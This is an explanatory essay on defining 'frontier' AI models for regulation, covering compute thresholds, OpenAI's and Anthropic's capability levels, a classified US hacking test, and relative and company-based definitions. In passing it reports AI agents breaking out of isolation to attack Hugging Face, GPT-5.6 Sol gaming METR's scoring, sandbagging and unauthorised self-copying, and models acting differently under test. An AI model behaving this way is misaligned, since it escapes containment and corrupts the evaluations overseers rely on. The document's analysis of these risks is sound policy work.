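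Reasoning models strengthen this objection. They improve their answers by computing for longer before they respond, and none of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed counts this inference compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computation their users pay for.

Caputo warned in early 2025 that many rules for frontier AI assumed that progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, and an estimate that the world's usable text was only about 20 times what a leading model already used. He expected that if developers turned to other methods, more companies would reach the frontier in different ways, and regulators could no longer use compute to single out a few of them.

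This has partly happened. Post-training accounted for much of the later progress, as with GPT-5, but the largest training runs also kept growing.

Legislators have dealt with part of the problem by counting reinforcement learning, the kind of training that teaches a model to reason. They have not counted the computation the finished model uses to answer, and adding it to the total would not help much. Training a dense model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. The model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If the user lets it work a hundred times longer, the answer takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. That extra computation might turn a failure into a success, but the training compute is still about 45 million times larger, so no threshold for the combined total would reflect the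 difference.

A regulator could instead count the compute a model uses to answer all its users. This model would have used as much compute on answers as on training after producing about 45 trillion tokens. But the total would mostly measure the model's popularity, and it wouldn't be known until long after release, so compute would lose the advantage of being known in advance.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates another gap. The small model inherits much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model can still fall below the threshold.

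Under New York's first RAISE Act, a model could also count as a frontier model if a developer had distilled it from an existing frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that this applied when the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The legislature removed the provision in March 2026, when it adopted California's definition.

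The $5 million minimum would have limited the clause in any case. If distillation became cheap enough, a developer could copy most of a frontier model's ability for less than that and fall outside the clause. Without a minimum, though, the clause would have covered students and hobbyists who distil models for small projects.

### Selecting models and judging them

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a model's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a compute threshold only has to determine which models developers must test. The tests would show which models are dangerous, and only those would face restrictions. Without a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every model, which large companies could afford but many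 start-ups could not.

Heim and Koessler answer Hooker similarly. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but say that she overlooks its limited role in the laws. Their description largely fits the laws, since the American ones mainly require disclosure and the EU lets providers contest the presumption.

A compute threshold can be used to decide which models must be tested. Testing will show which models above the threshold are harmless, but a dangerous model below it may go untested because no rule requires anyone to test it. A regulator can reduce that risk by lowering the threshold, but then more developers have to test models that turn out to be harmless.

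The reply also covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which the Transformer article assumes will happen in the models trained with the most compute. If tests found nothing dangerous at one level of compute, regulators could raise the threshold to the next. The article does not address what to do once models trained with less compute acquire the same ability, which is when a fixed threshold starts to fail in the worked example.

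The choice of threshold has mattered even for catching new abilities. GPT-4 was trained with on the order of 10^25 FLOP, and most of the best models of the next two and a half years used no more than three times as much. The American threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed most of them, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have caught many. Training runs have since grown, which has made the American threshold more useful for finding the newest models but less useful for catching older abilities in models trained with less compute.

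A law could use a second criterion to cover capable models trained with little compute. SB 1047's performance clause and New York's distillation clause would have done this, but legislators removed both. Of the measures now in force, only the EU AI Act can cover such models, because it lets the Commission designate a model whose training compute is below the threshold.

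## Defining the class by what models can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually at a dangerous task. Any model that reaches it comes under the rule or needs stronger safeguards. The threshold replaces training compute with a measure more closely tied to the danger.

The main advantage of defining the class by capability is that better training methods don't make the threshold obsolete. A rule that covers every model able to break into well-protected networks without human help still applies when developers learn to train such a model with much less compute. It also leaves out models that can't do this, however large they are.

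Legislators can define the class by specific tests and scores, or they can describe an ability in general terms and let someone else judge which models have it. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 took the general approach, covering models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. A model qualified even if it only reached that level after easy modification, and even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

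Deciding whether a model fits a capability-based definition is less objective than adding up its training compute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out. A capability threshold also can't by itself determine who must take precautions before training starts, because there is no model to test yet.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

People who set capability thresholds usually start with a kind of harm and then identify the model capabilities that could cause it. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

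The threat scenario might be someone with only basic scientific training making a known pathogen. Analysts ask what stops such people today. One obstacle is that written instructions leave out much of what laboratory workers learn by experience.

The ability to watch for is whatever would remove that obstacle. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous month's tools, every new model might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold, however much help they gave in total.

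Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure a model's ability to help someone make one indirectly. They give the model written questions about laboratory problems, have experts try to get dangerous help from it, or run trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without a model. Written questions are practical to use on every model, but a trial can take months.

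Someone then has to decide what result counts as crossing the threshold. A score of 80% on written questions does not measure how likely a novice is to succeed in the lab. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

The last step is to attach safeguards to the level. For biology, these could include tighter security for the model's weights and a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at "High", the lower of its two levels, and starting during development for a model at "Critical".

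OpenAI sets such levels only for abilities whose potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Abilities that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to assess go on a separate research list, which includes a model copying itself without permission and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). A capability threshold can therefore cover only dangers that someone has thought of and learned to test for, whereas a compute threshold covers a large model whatever its dangers turn out to be.

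### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's ratings for hacking show how quickly a company can use up a scale of this kind.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
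| When safeguards are due | Before release | During development and before release |
| First model | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026, without definite evidence that it had crossed the threshold. It also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex decision and after more tests of Astra, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

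The rating affected how OpenAI developed the model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the preliminary evidence on Astra, along with the Hugging Face incident, as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's tool use, and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

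OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, and its *Safety overview* (2026) of 3 September calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. For businesses that build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task would simply stop.

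In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed the release of models rated High if they had suitable safeguards, and that OpenAI would consider releasing even one rated Critical if a rival had already released something similar. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 version rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new one rates the underlying ability. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision also made the requirements for safeguards stricter. But a developer that writes its own thresholds can also remove them, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks, leaving political manipulation to its terms of service.

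*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that revision, called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also raised the concern that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. Less than 17 months later, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A threshold that looks remote when a company sets it can therefore become relevant within two years.

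A rule that requires secure tests only once a model reaches the Critical level would have started too late to cover the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack, which Axios attributes to another unreleased model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, so the company had not given that designation to the model that broke into Hugging Face. The danger came partly from the model's ability, but also from the agents' behavior in attacking an outside company and from the failure of the isolation that should have stopped them.

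In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. One problem for the new version to solve is that the old scale stops at Critical. Astra's successors will probably be Critical too, so no one will be able to tell from the rating when hacking ability has grown enough to need stronger safeguards than Astra's.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 anticipated this problem. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 as the level for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level.

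The promise suited a class of models that keeps improving. Anthropic had to keep its descriptions one level ahead of its own models, but it did not have to describe abilities several generations ahead, which nobody could do well. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. By then it had described a further threshold for biological and chemical weapons, based on whether a model could help state weapons programmes, but it had not fully specified the ASL-4 safeguards. It had therefore kept its 2023 promise more fully on defining abilities than on preparing its response to them.

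Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the response further. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

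Both companies therefore define dangerous abilities without reference to their rivals, but let competition influence how they respond when a model has them. Anthropic's change does not show that capability thresholds are badly designed. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the public gains little if a rival releases a similar model. A law that binds every developer in a market would remove much of this reason to abandon a pause, though it would not bind developers abroad who sell nothing there.

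Legislators have already given company thresholds some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks that include capability thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California and the EU. Companies can update their thresholds without waiting for a new statute, but they also get to choose how dangerous a model must be before the strongest safeguards apply.

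### The classified test in the June order

The US government also has a capability threshold, based on a classified test of hacking ability. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

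The order contains no compute figure, so a model trained with little compute could in principle qualify. It also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that narrow criteria could leave gaps. Because participation is voluntary, a major developer's refusal to take part could also leave gaps. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the exact threshold may never become public. A developer who wants to know whether a model is covered has to ask the government.

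On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the order's deadline for the voluntary framework, but it published neither the framework nor the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order makes both the threshold and the tests secret. The order did not classify the framework, but an official told Axios that the government still didn't have to "broadcast" it.

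Most of what outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) gives the same account, citing a person familiar with the briefing. Even the companies at the August meeting had to rely on memory because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

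The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covers. That month, the NSA, NIST and CISA published guidance for AI developers, with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The guidance does not set the threshold for covered models.

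If the leaked definition is accurate, the class is narrower than the order's wording suggests. The order defines the class by how well a model can hack, but under the framework a model must also be closed-source and among the best. An open-weight model as good at hacking as a covered one would fall outside the class, though its developer could never recall it. An older closed model could drop out of the class when better ones appeared, even if its hacking was as harmful as before. The definition therefore loses some of the appeal of a capability threshold. Fortune reports that some smaller developers fear the framework will favour closed models with the government's approval.

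Publishing the test questions would let developers train a model to do well or badly on them, and might reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies care about. Semafor's *View* defends secrecy about the wider review, arguing that its real use is to give the government a head start on attack and defence. The columnist doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so there may be little of value to publish.

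De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that governments can keep the tests secret without hiding the threshold. For decades, the US has published technical limits in its export controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public measure of compute or capability that tells developers whether to expect a review. This would reveal little about the tests. But hacking ability, unlike key length, isn't a number that anyone can check, so a practical public measure would probably rely on compute or a standard benchmark. The government would then use that proxy to decide which models to test, and use the capability test to decide which of them are covered.

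*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises another objection, that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers. But their assessment would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

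These defects matter more if developers can't ignore the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they no longer can after the export controls on Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. Both events came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of government pressure but not of how the threshold works.

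OpenAI later submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither side has to publish the result, so outsiders can't compare the NSA's threshold with OpenAI's Critical level, or tell whether a model OpenAI rates only High would be covered.

### How far measurements can differ

Even a published threshold needs a reliable measurement. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either result robust.

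Suppose a law covered models with a horizon above 40 hours. The same model, taking the same tests, would be far below the threshold under one scoring rule and far above it under the other. The two horizons differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as recent estimates suggest, this gap equals about 18 months of progress.

The right scoring rule depends on what the threshold is for. An employer who wants working software should count a cheating attempt as a failure. A regulator worried about hacking may not want to, because a model that defeats the scoring program has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. The regulator would need to look at how the model cheated, since copying an answer left in an open file takes much less skill than breaking into a protected one.

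A model that scores well on written biology tests may not help people succeed in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI did, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

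This is evidence against the strongest claims about the models of 2025. If those models had turned most novices into competent virologists, the trial would have shown it. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect, because only about nine people across both groups completed the sequence. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI more than triples the completion rate, from 6.6% to roughly 23%.

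The secondary results, by contrast, slightly favored the group with AI, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference also fell just short of significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

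The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. A regulator who insists on evidence of this quality will usually receive it for a model that is no longer the main concern. Quicker written tests produce results in time, but the regulator knows less about what those results mean.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

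### Precautionary classification

Developers have responded to this uncertainty by applying safeguards before they have proof that a model needs them. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google could not rule out several thresholds for its newest model either.

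The reasoning resembles the decision to buy insurance. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, r the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

Suppose p is 5%, the expected loss is $10 billion, and safeguards would prevent half of it. The safeguards are then worth up to $250 million, even though the model is probably harmless. Nobody knows these quantities precisely for a real model, but the example shows why a developer should not wait until p is close to 100% to add safeguards.

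The cost c includes disruption to users as well as the developer's spending. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 rejected more coding requests that were harmless, and Astra's safeguards can interrupt ordinary work. If testers can never rule out an ability, every new model will end up in the higher class, and the threshold will in practice be the point where the tests stop being informative. That point could be well below the level of danger the threshold was meant to mark.

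One remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Isolating a model during tests is a small burden compared with cancelling its release, so a finding of "cannot rule out" could be enough to require isolation, while delaying release would need stronger evidence. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra, tightening its internal controls in August on preliminary evidence and settling the limits on public access in September after further tests.

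A safety margin addresses a different problem, which is that a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The warning level therefore has to be low enough that a model just below it would still be safe after a fourfold increase. But the margin shouldn't be large enough to cover every dispute about measurement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a margin wide enough to cover both of METR's figures would have brought models under the rule about a year and a half early. It would be better to settle in advance how to score cheating than to widen the margin that far.

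A company can also reverse a precautionary rating whenever it likes, but a developer classified by law needs a way to contest the decision. A law could adapt the EU's procedure for compute by applying the rule to any developer whose model might have a dangerous ability, until the developer produced evidence that the model did not have it. A small developer might be unable to rule out an ability because it could not afford the tests. Using a compute threshold as a first filter would spare most such developers, but officials would need the power to order a test when they had a specific reason to suspect that a model below the threshold was dangerous.

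## Defining the class relative to the most advanced models

A capability threshold misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Some regulators may therefore prefer to cover the most advanced models of the day, whatever those models can do, and stop regulating each one after better models surpass it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that, all else equal, people understand the most capable systems least because those systems are new. It proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check leading developers' safety claims. Lessons from the strongest systems could also help auditors assess weaker ones that pose similar risks later. A regulator with few staff might therefore do best to study the leading developers first, so it knows what to look for when others catch up.

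### Four wordings

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, made voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The promises apply only to frontier AI, which the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

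Article 3(64) and *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act define "high-impact capabilities" in almost the same words, as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. These capabilities are the main reason a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk.

Read strictly, both wordings cover only the best model and any that tie with it. Most of the 16 companies would then have promised nothing about the models they were likely to build, which is very unlikely to be what they meant. Both wordings also leave unclear which capabilities a model has to match. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering. Neither would qualify if a model had to match the best in every subject, but if one subject were enough, a mediocre model with a single outstanding skill would qualify.

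The other two definitions allow a model to be up to a year behind the most advanced. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, uses its definition to decide who can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model "widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum made this broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model or system (a model together with the software around it) whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks.

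The two definitions also measure time from different events. The Forum counts from when a developer deploys a model widely. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so under the Forum's definition that model would not remove weaker models from the class, however long it existed. Under the other definition it could do so from April 2027, a year after Anthropic announced it, if whoever applied the definition counted a restricted model as part of the state of the art. The Forum's definition better addresses the worry about unknown abilities, because people find out what a model can do by using it, and they learn less in a year when few of them have access.

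### A one-year rule in practice

Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least as high on Epoch AI's index as the best model of a year earlier. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the law would have covered models that score 150 or more, because the best score a year before was GPT-5's 150. OpenAI's o3, which came out a few months before GPT-5 and scores 147.1, would have left the class in August 2026, when GPT-5 had been available for a year.

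On the same day, by contrast, a law that covered only models matching the best one would have covered Astra, at 166, but not Fable 5.1, at 164.

The scores of later models show where the one-year line will go next.

| Date | Lowest score covered | Model that sets the line | Example of a model that has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September 2026 | 150 | GPT-5 | o3 (147.1) |
| 3 September 2027 | 166 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 (162) |
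| 1 December 2027 | 174 or more | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra (166) |

Developers can calculate this threshold a year in advance because it depends on models that already exist. In September 2026, a company planning a model for the following September could see that the law would cover it if it scored about 166 points or more. Under the strict wording, developers get no such notice, because a rival's release a week before theirs can determine whether their model matches the best one.

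Revisions to scores make the line less precise. Epoch first gave Astra a score of 166 and later changed it to 169, a difference about as large as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. A recalculation could therefore move a model into or out of the class even if the model itself hasn't changed. A law could avoid this by fixing each model's score on a set date.

The size of the class also depends on how fast models improve. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent rate, a developer whose best model trails the leader by 6 points is about five months behind, so the law covers its model. If progress slowed to 4 points a year, the same gap would equal 18 months, and the model would fall outside the class. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. A smaller class makes sense if regulators only want to study unfamiliar models, since fewer would be appearing,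 but less sense if the models just behind the leader are dangerous.

### A relative line for compute

A law can also use training compute to set a threshold relative to the most advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier AI partly as the models with the largest training runs yet and says governments intend the compute threshold to rise, so that it affects only a few systems. Belfield thinks regulators could then concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals, which assume that more compute will keep driving progress.

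Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Setting it at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 a year, and at about a thirtieth, 20 to 24. For a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, their median forecast is a total of 81 models by the end of 2028.

The steadiness follows largely from how they built the forecast. They assume that models within a factor of ten of the largest will keep taking about 90% of the compute that goes into training released models, as they did in 2023. In a simplified version of their method, the yearly number of such models is

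N ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

where s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute and a is the average size of the models in the group, as a fraction of the largest. The total amount of compute does not appear in the formula, so growth alone doesn't change the number. If s is 16%, near the middle of the range Kumar and Manning assume, and a is 0.4, the formula gives 14 models.

The number of models changes with competition among the biggest developers. If the largest run used half of the year's training compute, the formula would give 4 or 5 models. If many companies could afford runs of similar size and the largest used only a twentieth, it would give 45. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

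A slowdown can therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of relative threshold. If the largest runs stop growing while other developers catch up, more models fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and the class grows. When Kumar and Manning fixed the largest run for 2024 at the size of GPT-4o, their median count of models in the class rose to 31. Under the one-year rule for capability, slower progress shrinks the class unless other developers catch up.

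### Releasing models once regulators understand them

A one-year rule uses time as a proxy for how well regulators understand a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a more direct "epistemic" definition, under which a model leaves the class when regulators know enough about its capabilities and risks. The precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats any chemical missing from an official list as new.

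The listed chemicals are familiar, but some are potentially dangerous. A similar list for AI would exempt a model from the scrutiny meant for unknown models, while other rules could still deal with its known dangers. For example, a regulator might study a model for a year and conclude that it can help people make weapons. The regulator would then have a stronger reason to restrict the model, even though it was no longer unknown.

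Models are also harder to list than chemicals because a model, unlike a chemical, can change or turn out to have new abilities after release. A regulator would have to list a particular version of a model and be able to remove it from the list if someone discovered a new danger.

According to the analysis, an epistemic definition might be hard to apply. Legislators would probably have to choose a proxy for unknown capabilities or let a regulator classify models through a set procedure. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110 was partly such a proxy. The most capable models at the time had used at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model above the threshold would have been a significant step into the unknown. The threshold stopped serving that purpose once developers were used to models of that size.

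Sorting the models individually would be more accurate, but models could then leave the class only as fast as officials could review them. If officials could review 6 models a year and developers released 20, the class would grow by 14 a year and fill up with models nobody was worried about.

### Models that drop out

A model is just as capable after it leaves the class. Under the one-year rule in the example, Claude Fable 5, one of the two models covered by the June 2026 suspension, would have left the class by September 2027. Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking, would have left by December 2027.

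Supporters of a relative line can reply that, by then, anyone will be able to get the same abilities from an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Suppose a new hacking ability first appears in a leading model in January. Based on the institute's figures, open-weight models should have it between May and August. The one-year rule starts to exempt models that capable from the duties the following January. By then, attackers could have been using an open-weight model with the ability for five to eight months, so keeping the duties on older closed models would do little to stop them.

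These lags are also a reason to prefer a one-year margin to a shorter one. The one-year rule still covers the first open-weight models with the ability when their developers decide whether to publish them, which is the last chance to prevent publication. A six-month margin would exclude a model that trailed by seven months, and a law that covered only models matching the best would usually exclude open-weight models.

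However, two models are a small sample, and a lag in general ability doesn't show when any particular dangerous ability will become public. Developers of open-weight models could remove some dangerous knowledge before publishing, and an ability that spread slowly could still be rare when the rule stopped covering the models that had it. The reply is weaker still for biological weapons, where defenders may gain little from a year's warning. Even if an attacker can already download one dangerous model, a later developer could make another that is cheaper or easier to use, and the one-year rule would not require that developer to test it.

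### Agreeing on a ranking

Defining a capability threshold relative to the most advanced models requires an agreed ranking of models, and Article 3(64) gives no method for producing one. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests a method. Testers would run each model on a varied set of benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, would then set the weights for combining the results, based on how scores vary together across many models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached that of a chosen reference model.

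The method relies on the fact that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which three combined measures accounted for 97% of the variation in models' capabilities. Testers could save work by ruling out a model that did poorly on individual benchmarks, without running the whole set.

The study uses GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model and leaves the actual choice to the enforcement authority. That choice largely determines how many models the law covers. Using the best model of a year ago gives a one-year rule, and the strict reading of Article 3(64) requires using today's best. Until officials replace the reference model, the threshold is in effect absolute, like "more powerful than GPT-4" in the 2023 open letter. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, which would raise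 the bar in steps.

A developer whose model would score just above the threshold has a reason to make it do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose safeguards against this. They also suggest that private benchmarks could reduce the risk that models have seen the questions in training.

A general ranking also misses specialised models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that a law could set several thresholds, one for general ability and each of the others for a particular risk, and cover any system that meets at least one.

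### Adding an absolute floor

Maldonado wants Congress to commission a definition that is based on the capabilities relevant to severe risks and changes as technology advances. She also wants the class to stay small. Those aims conflict once many developers have models with the same dangerous capability, because keeping the class small then means leaving out some dangerous models.

Legislators could cover both the newest models and dangerous older ones by adding an absolute test to the relative one. The law would cover a model if it was within a year of the best or if it had one of a few listed dangerous abilities. Fable 5 would then stop meeting the relative test in 2027 but stay under the law if it was good enough at hacking. A small biology model that never came near the top of the general ranking would also be covered if it could help someone design a pathogen.

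The "or" in this rule is essential because it keeps dangerous older models covered. The Trump administration's framework reportedly joins its conditions with "and", so it can stop covering such models.

A provider can rebut the EU's fixed presumption at 10^25 FLOP if its model trails the most advanced ones, so the presumption does not give the EU's relative definition a firm floor. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". If the Commission has individually designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can later ask it to reconsider the designation. A model that falls behind can therefore leave the class while keeping its dangerous abilities, although the Commission may refuse the request. The Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use the model, which may keep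 a popular older one in the class.

A floor brings back the problem the relative line was meant to solve, since the number of models above the floor will keep growing. Legislators could limit the burden by giving the two groups different duties. Developers of the newest models would test broadly and report what they found, because nobody yet knows what to look for. Developers of older models above the floor would only have to guard against the listed danger, for which tests and safeguards should already exist.

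## Regulating developers instead of models

A definition that classifies models needs frequent revision because the models keep changing. Legislators could instead regulate the companies that build them. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, the law covers a company based on its spending, revenue or activities, and the company's duties cover how it operates as well as what it releases. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest case for this approach. It proposes keeping some rules on models and uses but making large developers the main target.

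### Why companies are an easier target

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin by arguing that model definitions go out of date quickly. SB 1047's compute threshold was meant to cover the generation after GPT-4, which most people expected to need far larger training runs. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models. The smaller one, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

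Even if legislators changed the threshold, they would still have to decide which computation counts toward it. For example, when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, they would have to decide whether to count the same work twice. If models start learning while people use them, the computation that serves users might also count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to find a better design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. States could count computation differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

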